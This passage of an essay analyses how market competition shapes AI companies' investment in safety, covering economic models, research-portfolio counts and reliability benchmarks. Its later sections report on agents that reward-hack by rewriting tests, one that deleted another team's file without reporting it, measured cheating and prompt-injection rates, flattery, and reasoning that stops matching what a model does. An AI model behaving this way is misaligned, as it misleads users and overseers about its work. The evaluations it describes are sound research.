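Tsoy also considers what happens if a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, assuming perfect enforcement. A rule for the agencies has no effect if it is below their target. If it is above the target, their chatbots become safer, and the provider does not cut back in response. A rule for the provider alone mostly shifts work from the agencies to the provider. The agencies add less data, and their chatbots are no safer until the rule demands more than the agencies' target. Very strict rules might make the agencies give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market.

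Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying conclusion. In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist, such as a medical software firm, then adapts the system and can make it safer still. The product earns more the safer it is, and the two companies share the revenue. Suppose they split it equally, the revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. The formulas then give these results:

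| Rule | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A rule that requires only the specialist to meet a safety level of 0.38 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.38. Without the rule, a developer that does less safety work ends up with a less safe product and earns less revenue. The rule removes this incentive by making the specialist cover any shortfall, so the developer stops paying for safety altogether.

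Regulating both companies doubles the level of safety and leaves both better off. They could not get this result by agreement, because the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Weak rules do not backfire in Tsoy's model because the agencies already make up for a careless provider, so the provider can't shift any more of the work onto them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done. A regulator would therefore want to know whether a bank does more safety training of its own when its supplier does less. If it does, a weak rule is harmless. Neither paper has evidence on this.

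### Newcomers with less to lose

Concern for its reputation motivates a company to make safe products only if it has a reputation to lose. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a market with an established company and a newcomer. The public and regulators watch the established company more closely, so it has to meet a stricter safety standard. Each company decides how to divide its training data between teaching good performance and teaching safety. These goals partly conflict. For instance, a model with more safety training may hedge too much. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance an "alignment tax".

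Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the newcomer can match the established company's performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established company's data is unlimited. This is because the established company has to use some of its data for safety, a handicap that extra data can't remove. With values based on real language models, the amount of data the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to the established company's data. At larger scales, it grows only 8-fold when the established company's data grows 16-fold. Beyond a certain scale, it stops growing.

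Jagadeesan and colleagues present this as good news for competition, because it makes a market dominated by a few companies easier to enter. It is more troubling for safety, because if reputation makes the leaders careful, it also helps less careful companies catch up. The less careful companies' advantage shrinks as the two groups' safety standards get closer, or as safety and performance come to require the same training. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume the difference in scrutiny instead of measuring it, and they use linear regression, a far simpler technique than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. The customers in their model also care only about performance, so a company can't attract them by making a safer product.

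### When rivals' biases cancel out

Competition might serve users well even if no company shares their exact goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults AI models made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drugs. One company's extra sale is another's lost sale, so when the companies' aims are averaged, the biases cancel out and only the patient's interest remains.

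Collina and colleagues' general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' aims is close to the user's. In the version closest to an ordinary market, each company fixes how its model will behave, and the user tries them all and picks the one that serves her best. They prove that in any equilibrium she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. If she did much worse, any company could win her over by offering the perfectly aligned model. In an equilibrium, no company would gain from doing so. Because a weighted average of their aims is close to hers, she could not gain much from the switch either, so she must already be doing nearly as well.

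For this to work, the user must work out how useful each model would be across all the questions she will ask, make the best use of the one she chooses, and switch if another company offers something better. In another version, she consults every model, knows how each will respond, and draws the right conclusions from all the answers. In a third, she can make some mistakes in her final choice but must report her beliefs honestly during the conversation. These conditions are hard to meet when users can't directly observe how safe a model is.

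Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition on aims is plausible. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's values. They then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to imitate companies that had tried to match those values and slightly missed. The best weighted average of the 100 versions' ratings was substantially closer to the user's ratings than any single version's were. They got similar results with film ratings and opinion surveys, where they compared the models with real people. These results support the condition, but they do not show that AI companies compete in the way the theorem requires.

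Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the companies share. If every drug company would rather the doctor prescribed something than recommended exercise, competition among them won't help a patient who needs exercise. And the theorem protects only the user's aims, so competition of this kind will tend to get better malware for a criminal who wants it.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many users who want different things. If companies can tailor a model to each user, competition can still serve all of them. But if each company has to offer everyone the same model, as with open models, there are equilibria in which no user learns anything useful. A company may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

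### The safety that does not help a company win

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has argued that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. A critic objected that buyers of cars and baby products willingly pay for safety. The critic thought AI would be different only because it can harm people who neither develop nor buy it. If AI endangered only its developers and their customers, the critic argued, competition would not reduce safety in any undesirable way.

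Dafoe replied that they were using the word "safety" for different things. He agreed that companies will invest in safety if it helps them win, but he used the word only for safety measures that don't help a company win. An extra month of testing that no customer will notice counts, but human-feedback training that makes a chatbot more popular does not, and neither do brakes that help sell a car. Companies neglect this kind of safety most when they are closely matched, and less when the outcome depends mostly on luck.

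He also disagreed that the whole problem comes from harm to outsiders. Such harm makes a race worse, but people take too many risks in a race even if they endanger only themselves, just as bidders spend too much in an auction where the losers also pay. The careful-or-hasty example supports him on this point, since both firms chose haste even though the accidents hurt nobody else.

Dafoe's definition makes his claim defensible but close to a truism, that companies under pressure neglect whatever doesn't help them win. It also doesn't show how much safety work falls into that category, and what falls into it can change. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that interpretability had been worth nothing commercially for about four years, and that this was only just beginning to change.

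## The case that it depends on the issue

If companies under pressure neglect only the safety work that doesn't help them win, competition should improve some properties of AI models and damage others. This view can be tested only if its proponents say in advance which properties they expect to improve and which they expect to get worse.

Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties. These points suggest four questions about any particular issue. Can buyers observe the property? Do they bear the harm when it is missing? Can the company keep the benefit of its work? Does the work reduce speed or usefulness now?

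### Four questions to ask about an issue

Before paying for a model to sort its customers' emails, a bank can run two models on last year's emails and count the mistakes, so a company that improves accuracy can expect to win business. The bank can't easily tell whether either model would help a stranger make nerve gas, and it has little reason to try. What outsiders can observe also changes over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, grades nine AI companies so that people can compare their safety practices.

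Buyers may notice a flaw and still tolerate it if it harms someone else. A landlord whose AI screening tool wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten takes the next person on the list.

Whether a company can keep the benefits of safety and reliability work to itself depends on the kind of work. Making its own servers more reliable helps only its own customers, but publishing a way to detect when a model is lying also helps every rival. If the company kept that method secret, it could still be harmed by a rival's lying model.

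Some safety work makes a product better at launch, as training on human feedback did. Other work delays a release, uses up chips or makes the model refuse more requests. The timing of the benefit matters as much as its size. If a rival is about to release a better model, a company may put off work on a safety method it expects to need badly in three years.

A company will do safety work that makes its product better now, even if no customer ever learns of the safety benefit. If the work has a real cost, it is profitable only when buyers can see the result, care about it, and reward this company more than its rivals. If any one of these conditions fails, the company may not do the work, even if the others hold. Courts and regulators can change the outcome, so the answers to the four questions indicate what a company would do if only its customers mattered.

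### What a monopolist would neglect too

As with the misuse filter, low investment alone does not show that competition is the cause. The fifth question to ask about each issue is therefore whether a company with no rivals would neglect it too.

A monopolist might underinvest in quality even when only its own customers are affected. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced the problem to the limited information in prices. A seller can learn from its sales how much quality matters to customers who are close to buying or leaving, but not how much it is worth to inframarginal customers, who would have bought the product anyway.

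In a hypothetical example of this effect, one company sells the only AI assistant on the market and charges everyone $240 a year. Its customers are 500 doctors, who value the assistant at $300 a year, and 500 casual users, who value it at exactly $240. For $5,000 a year, the company could make the assistant flag its low-confidence answers. This would add $20 of value for each doctor and $2 for each casual user, or $11,000 in total.

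| Choice | Price | Customers | Revenue | Revenue less cost of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | $240 | 1,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Feature, keeping everyone | $242 | 1,000 | $242,000 | $237,000 |
| Feature, doctors only | $320 | 500 | $160,000 | $155,000 |

The company doesn't build the feature, although it is worth more than twice what it costs. A regulator who wanted to correct this would need to know the feature's average value across all customers, which is $11, but could learn only the $2 from the price the company can charge. Spence saw this as a difficult information problem for regulators.

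Selling doctors a more expensive version would help, and AI companies already sell their models in several tiers. But in *Screening in digital monopolies*, Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) study a monopolist that can make and sell worse versions of its digital goods at no extra cost. The monopolist still invests less in its best version than would be efficient, and some of its customers get a degraded one.

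A rival could solve the doctors' problem by making an assistant for doctors, but more rivals would not help the hospital attacked with malware.

### Ten issues

Hijacked instructions are commands that an attacker hides in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Readable reasoning means that a model works through a problem in words people can follow, so its maker can check whether it is cheating. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

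The rows run from the issues on which competing companies should do best to those on which they should do worst.

| Issue | Can buyers see it? | Do buyers bear the harm? | Does the company keep the benefit? | Does the work cost speed or usefulness now? | Would a monopolist neglect it too? | Expected investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | yes | yes | yes | very little | partly | high |
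| Task accuracy | mostly | mostly | yes | no, it adds usefulness | partly | high |
| Run-to-run consistency | after repeated use | yes | yes | a little | partly | high for business customers |
| Resistance to hijacked instructions | after an attack | mostly | mostly | some | partly | rises after incidents |
| Admitting uncertainty | rarely | mostly | partly | some | partly | moderate |
| Avoiding flattery of users | partly, and many enjoy it | mostly | partly | yes, in popularity | less | low in consumer products |
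| Protection of weights from theft | no | rarely | partly | yes | partly | enough to stop ordinary thieves |
| Readable reasoning | partly | rarely | little | not yet | less | high until it has a cost |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse | no | rarely | little | yes | mostly | low |
| Preventing loss of control | no | along with everyone else | little | yes | partly | lowest |

These answers are judgements, and a reader who knows the products well might change several of them. A monopolist would do only part of the work on uptime because its customers have nowhere else to go. It would probably do somewhat better on loss of control than competing firms would, as in the models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Polborn, but it would still ignore most of the possible damage to everyone else.

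### Flattery, stolen weights and readable reasoning

**Flattery** is one of three issues that are hard to classify. By most of the tests, companies should be competing to get rid of it, because users read the answers themselves and bear the harm if they put their savings into a bad business plan that the chatbot praised. But users who read "this is a strong idea" can't tell whether the model would have written the same about a weak one, and they may like the praise. If they rate flattering answers higher and come back more often, a company that trains on their ratings will produce more flattery, and a company that stops may lose them to a rival.

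The effect of competition on flattery depends on the customer. A software firm that pays for an agent to review its code wants to hear about the mistakes, and will soon notice if the agent approves everything. Competition should therefore reduce flattery in business tools, but may increase it in consumer apps that depend on people's attention. Flattery's low placement in the table applies only to consumer apps.

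The **theft of model weights** hurts the company itself, which loses an asset that was very expensive to make, so it has a strong private reason to invest in security. But its loss is much the same whether the thief is a start-up that wants a cheap model or a group that wants to attack a power grid. Its security budget therefore reflects the commercial value of the weights and leaves out most of the danger to others.

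These two quantities also diverge over time. New models bring in most of the money, so an older one may be worth little to its maker while it is still useful to an attacker. Strict security also slows down the company's own researchers, who work with the weights every day. Competition can strengthen or weaken the incentive to secure the weights, because a company with rivals loses more from a theft and also from slow research. Theft is not a concern for open models, because their weights are already public.

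**Readable reasoning** may be the most unusual of the ten, because companies currently get it with almost no extra effort. Models that write out their steps tend to give better answers, and their makers can then read those steps. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders of work on monitoring such reasoning. Monitoring relies on the written steps matching what the model is doing, and further training can make the two diverge.

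Suppose a developer finds that a model reasons better, or more cheaply, in a form that nobody can read. The first company to switch would gain speed, and its customers would notice only that the product had improved. Its competitors would then have the same reason to follow as the companies that dropped a month of testing. A safety property that companies seem to provide reliably for years can therefore disappear within a few releases, even if no company changes its attitude to safety.

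### Checking the order

The order of the table is a prediction, and several findings would count against it. Companies might spend as much on preventing loss of control as on accuracy. Flattery might fall fastest in the apps that face the most competition. Or a company with a long lead might neglect the same issues as companies in a close race, which would suggest that rivalry doesn't matter much.

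In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published grades that provide a rough check. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains. Grades were lowest in existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got better than a D+ in that domain, and six failed. In current harms, the best grade was a B− and only two companies failed.

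This fits the prediction but isn't strong evidence for it. The experts graded against absolute standards, and nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people, so a company could spend heavily on the problem and still get a D. The current-harms grades also cover topics such as military use and privacy, which don't match the upper rows of the table.

### A forecast from 2024

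A better test would be a forecast about particular kinds of safety work, made before the outcome is known. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) made such a forecast in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into areas. For each area, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its models more useful.

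Their test overlaps with the four questions. Research improves a company's reputation only if outsiders can see it, and research that makes a model more useful pays for itself. They left the values of founders and staff out of the analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice between areas.

| Research area | Papers | Share | What they expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
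| Training on human feedback | 31 | 39% | continued work |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | continued work |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | 13% | continued work |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | 11% | continued work |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% | some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | neglect |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | some growth |
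| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | 1% | neglect |
| Safety of several AI systems together | 0 | 0% | neglect |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | some growth |

The largest area also has the clearest commercial benefit, as the four questions would suggest. Within it, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer techniques that already worked over speculative ones such as having two models debate each other in front of a human judge.

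Interpretability fits this pattern less well, because customers hardly notice it and it benefits the product only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that the company's history and values might explain this better than any general incentive. The number of papers on testing could also mislead, because companies want tests they can show to regulators but also have a reason to design tests their own models will pass.

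The three areas marked for neglect each had a particular drawback for a company:

- **Deliberately misaligned models** serve the same purpose as laboratory mice. Researchers train a simple model to deceive, for example, and then see whether safety training removes the habit. A company that publishes such work may alarm the public and invite regulation. It may also hurt itself in court, because a firm that knew about a flaw looks more negligent.
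- **Safety of several AI systems together** concerns accidents that no single system causes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and the stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars. If nobody can say whose system was at fault, no company has much to gain from fixing the problem. Companies might also need to work together on it, which could raise antitrust concerns.
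- **Safety by design** means building AI in a fundamentally different way, for instance with mathematical proofs that the risk stays below a set level. It might take many years, and the resulting systems might at first be less capable than today's.

### What the companies did next

The forecast about deliberately misaligned models was wrong. Arb Research's list of work for 2025 includes Anthropic's tests of lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models and OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this research against its incentives, because its researchers pioneered it, but they did not expect it to spread to other companies.

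One possible explanation is that the research became useful. Developers had begun to see ordinary models cheat on their training tasks, and a programming agent that cheats is a bad product. Arb Research describes inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model doesn't generalise from it to worse behaviour. Most of the industry funds work on it. If this explanation is right, the general approach is still sound, but it was a mistake to treat the answers as fixed.

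The other two forecasts of neglect have held up better so far. Nearly all the work that Arb Research lists under the companies' names concerns one model at a time, though a Meta paper on training agents to collaborate for safety is a partial exception. All of the listed work seems to assume the usual way of building AI. Interest in how AI systems behave together has instead grown in shared forums. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on AI agents that makes "multi-agent stability" one of its ten principles, and its steering committee includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI companies cooperate on safety. This is roughly what one would expect for a problem whose solution benefits everyone and no company in particular.

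Two of the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected to grow have grown. Control research tries to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is working against its makers. The researchers' sample contained no company papers on control, but by the end of 2025 Anthropic had a control team and Google DeepMind had a team on loss of control. Research on honesty has also grown. Delaney and colleagues thought honesty would be extremely valuable to companies, although they reported that chatbots often claim to share a user's opinions and repeat more misconceptions to users who seem less educated. Honesty about facts and honesty towards the user may well differ in commercial value.

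Papers are a poor measure of effort, since companies keep some of their best work secret. Delaney and colleagues thought this especially likely for robustness, where publishing a defence can help the attackers. Arb Research's estimates of staff are an alternative, though they are rough and include people outside the companies:

| Kind of work | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour through training | more than 500 |
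| Filters and monitors on models in use | more than 100 |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 10–50 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 5–50 |

Staffing is highest for the work that most improves the product and among the lowest for the work that matters only if a model turns against its developers. Arb Research also estimates that the safety team makes up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies. These figures don't show what the companies would do without rivals.

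### Research on products in everyday use

Delaney and colleagues looked only at large-scale risks and at research on how to develop AI. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

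Safety research as a whole made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent). But Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and that universities had come to do most of the research on bias. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely.

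They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses, and gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. Only 67 company papers, or 4 percent, dealt with these subjects, compared with 217 university papers, or 6 percent. Dividing one count by the other shows where companies do relatively more or less:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | University papers for each company paper |
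|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |

Companies devote about twice as large a share of their attention as universities do to accuracy, which buyers can see and will pay for, and about a third as large a share to misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the buyer. Both results fit the four questions. Flattery and persuasion fit less well because the ratio is close to the overall average, but six papers are too few to draw a conclusion from. Medicine's ratio may be high because universities work closely with hospitals.

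The small difference between 4 and 6 percent also weakens any explanation based on profit. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet they too wrote little about these subjects. Neither group had any papers on addiction to AI or on the relationships people form with it. *Brainrot* (2026) finds that this gap has lasted, even though leading AI conferences published more than 2,000 papers on AI safety in 2025. The most common subject was information hazards, such as leaks of private data. Researchers' habits and the difficulty of getting data about real users probably explain part of what looks like commercial neglect.

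Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think has drawn companies towards speculative dangers and away from the harm that products do now. This nearly reverses the order in the table, where loss of control comes last. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues instead that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks, and that competition is driving a race to the bottom on them.

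Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A paper on aligning models can count as work on existential risk even if it mainly makes chatbots better at following instructions. And a company may study addiction closely without publishing the results, because they could help someone sue it. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies hold nearly all the records of how people use their products, so outsiders can't check. Their count is good evidence of what companies tell the public but much weaker evidence of what they spend.

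### Safety work that companies would do anyway

Some people who fund or do safety research conclude from this that work companies would have paid for anyway changes very little. Suppose a charity gives a company a method for stopping embarrassing answers. If the company spends only as much on safety as is profitable, it no longer needs to develop its own method. It spends the savings on capability, and may even advance faster as a result. They therefore think donors should pay for work that fails the four questions, such as ambitious research with no commercial use.

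Similarly, in Tsoy's model, travel agencies add less of their own safety data when the provider collects more. But Tsoy also finds that subsidies raise total investment. A subsidy makes additional safety work cheaper, which gives the company a reason to do more, whereas a finished method only replaces work the company had already planned.

The argument depends on companies adjusting their budgets almost completely, and nobody has shown that they do. A free method may also reach a careless company that would never have paid to develop it. The argument's supporters concede that it matters who does the work. Someone who cares about the outcome may fix a problem properly, while a company that wants only to avoid bad publicity may hide the symptoms.

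They also argue that visible failures frighten companies and governments into doing more about safety, which makes failures rarer, so concern fades again. After AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, the commercial reasons to invest in security and control became much stronger. If so, research that prevents small, visible failures could delay the alarm that would prompt action on larger ones. But the alarm only helps if the failures come early enough and look enough like the real danger. A model that behaves well because it has learned that people are watching would give no warning.

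## Whether buyers can see the property and want it

A shop that wants an AI agent to handle refunds can send it the same request ten times and count how often it gets the refund right. If customers can push AI companies to improve anything, it should be this kind of reliability, because buyers can measure it and the mistakes hurt them. They also say they want it. Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in Anthropic's survey of more than 80,000 people, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

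### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They divide it into consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability (whether an agent signals that it may fail) and safety, by which they mean only that an agent's failures do little damage.

They measure these four dimensions in twelve ways, all meant to be separate from accuracy. The simplest is outcome consistency. If an agent passes a task in a fraction p of its runs, its score for that task is (2p − 1)²:

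| Passes in 10 runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.64 |
| 8 | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |

An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it, which makes sense because a shop can then avoid giving the agent that task. Suppose one agent always passes 80 of a shop's 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while a second agent passes each of the 100 tasks eight times in ten. A normal benchmark would rank them equal, since both are 80 percent accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.36. The shop can give the first agent the 80 tasks it always passes without checking its work, whereas someone has to check everything the second one does. If the second agent handles five refunds a day, it will get them all right only about one day in three.

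Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

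Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Models from all three companies scored about the same, and the researchers conclude that the whole industry has reached a plateau.

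Some parts of reliability did improve. The newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still their most common violation. They were also better calibrated, which means that when they said they were 80 percent sure, they were right closer to 80 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers had trained for both deliberately. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without showing its owner which work to check, for example if it says "80 percent" about every task and passes 80 percent of them. Models got better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones.

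It is hard to know how much the market is to blame for this. Close scores alone are weak evidence, since companies that compete fiercely over a property can also end up level. Close scores combined with slow progress suggest more strongly that companies aren't competing on the property. But progress may also be slow because consistency is hard to achieve. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can do the same task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

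There is also good reason to think buyers aren't pressing very hard for reliability. Most benchmarks publish one accuracy figure from one run, so buyers compare models on that figure. Measuring reliability costs more. Testing one model on 100 tasks, with five ordinary runs of each task and one run of each of five rewordings, takes 1,000 runs instead of 100. Many buyers have a person check the work instead, which Rabanser and colleagues think is how programming assistants became so popular despite being unreliable. The unreliability still takes up staff time, but no comparison of models includes that time.

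The forecast in the table of issues, that investment in run-to-run consistency for business customers would be high, was therefore probably too optimistic. It may still prove right, because the evidence is limited. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and ran each with only one version of the software that connects a model to its tools. The newest models they tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which might be more consistent.

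### A public ranking of cheating

An agent that cheats is harder to catch than one that is inconsistent, because when it cheats successfully, it appears to have done the task. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent may rewrite the test instead of fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking. The buyer bears much of the harm, so he wants to avoid reward hacking, but he may not discover it for months.

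Outside testers can solve this problem by checking many models once and publishing the results. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

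Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. These are some of the scores that Gray Swan and Faisal give:

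| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open models | various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

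The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the exact order at the top means little, but the difference between 4 percent and 60 percent is far too large to be chance.

An optimist could attribute this spread to customer demand. OpenAI and Anthropic, which took the first seven places, sell a great deal to programmers and businesses, the customers who lose the most when an agent fakes its results. On this view, the companies with the most demanding customers have done the most about cheating.

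But if customers punished cheating severely, a model that cheats in more than half of these tests probably couldn't stay on the market. The gap between one company's models can be nearly as wide as the gap between companies. Google sells Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8 percent, so it can evidently make a model that cheats much less than Flash does. Google sells the Flash line on speed and price, so buyers may knowingly accept the cheating to get a cheap model, or they may not know about it.

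The second explanation seems more likely for now, since most buyers had little information before December. The spread mainly shows how differently companies behaved when customers couldn't compare them. The next year will be a better test of market discipline. If the ranking matters to buyers, the models near the bottom should lose customers or their successors should improve faster than everyone else's. Google's improvement between Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 isn't evidence of this, because it came before the ranking. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

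The tracker may be less help to a buyer who just wants the safest company. Google did best against hijacked instructions. Fifteen attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A bank whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably choose a different model from a software firm whose agent works alone on code, but both have to know which danger applies to them.

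Cheating rates also vary with the test. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating while testing models' hacking skills. The models had to find a hidden piece of text without going outside set limits, and nobody prompted them to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its results as lower bounds, since the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

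Those rates are several times higher than the best ones in Gray Swan's ranking, and much closer together. They come from older models and different tasks, so the two sets of results don't conflict. But a buyer who remembers only that some model "cheats 0.8 percent of the time", without the tasks it was tested on, will overestimate how much he knows about the model.

Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to the AI developers it ranks, although it funds its public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps the test questions secret so that they stay out of training data, which makes the scores harder to game but harder for outsiders to check.

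### Scores that reward guessing

Publishing a score can also make a product worse if the score measures the wrong thing. In the 1990s, English hospitals that competed on waiting times shortened them, but their death rates, which nobody published, rose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar has happened with AI models and made-up facts.

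In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Part of the problem arises before any company chooses what to reward. A model first learns from a huge collection of text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let anyone work out one from the others. Kalai and colleagues show that the model would make errors even if the text contained no mistakes. For instance, if 20 percent of the birthdays appear exactly once in the text, we should expect a model at this stage to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

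Developers could then train the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most benchmarks penalise this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 percent chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model would do better to admit ignorance. Under that rule, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent.

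OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows apply the two scoring rules to them:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, minus 1 for each wrong answer | −4 | −51 |

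Under the usual leaderboard scoring, which counts only right answers, o4-mini does slightly better than the newer model. It gives 2 more right answers per 100 questions, but also 49 more wrong ones, so it would rank lower if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.04 points (2 divided by 49). A user would have to be almost indifferent to false information to prefer o4-mini.

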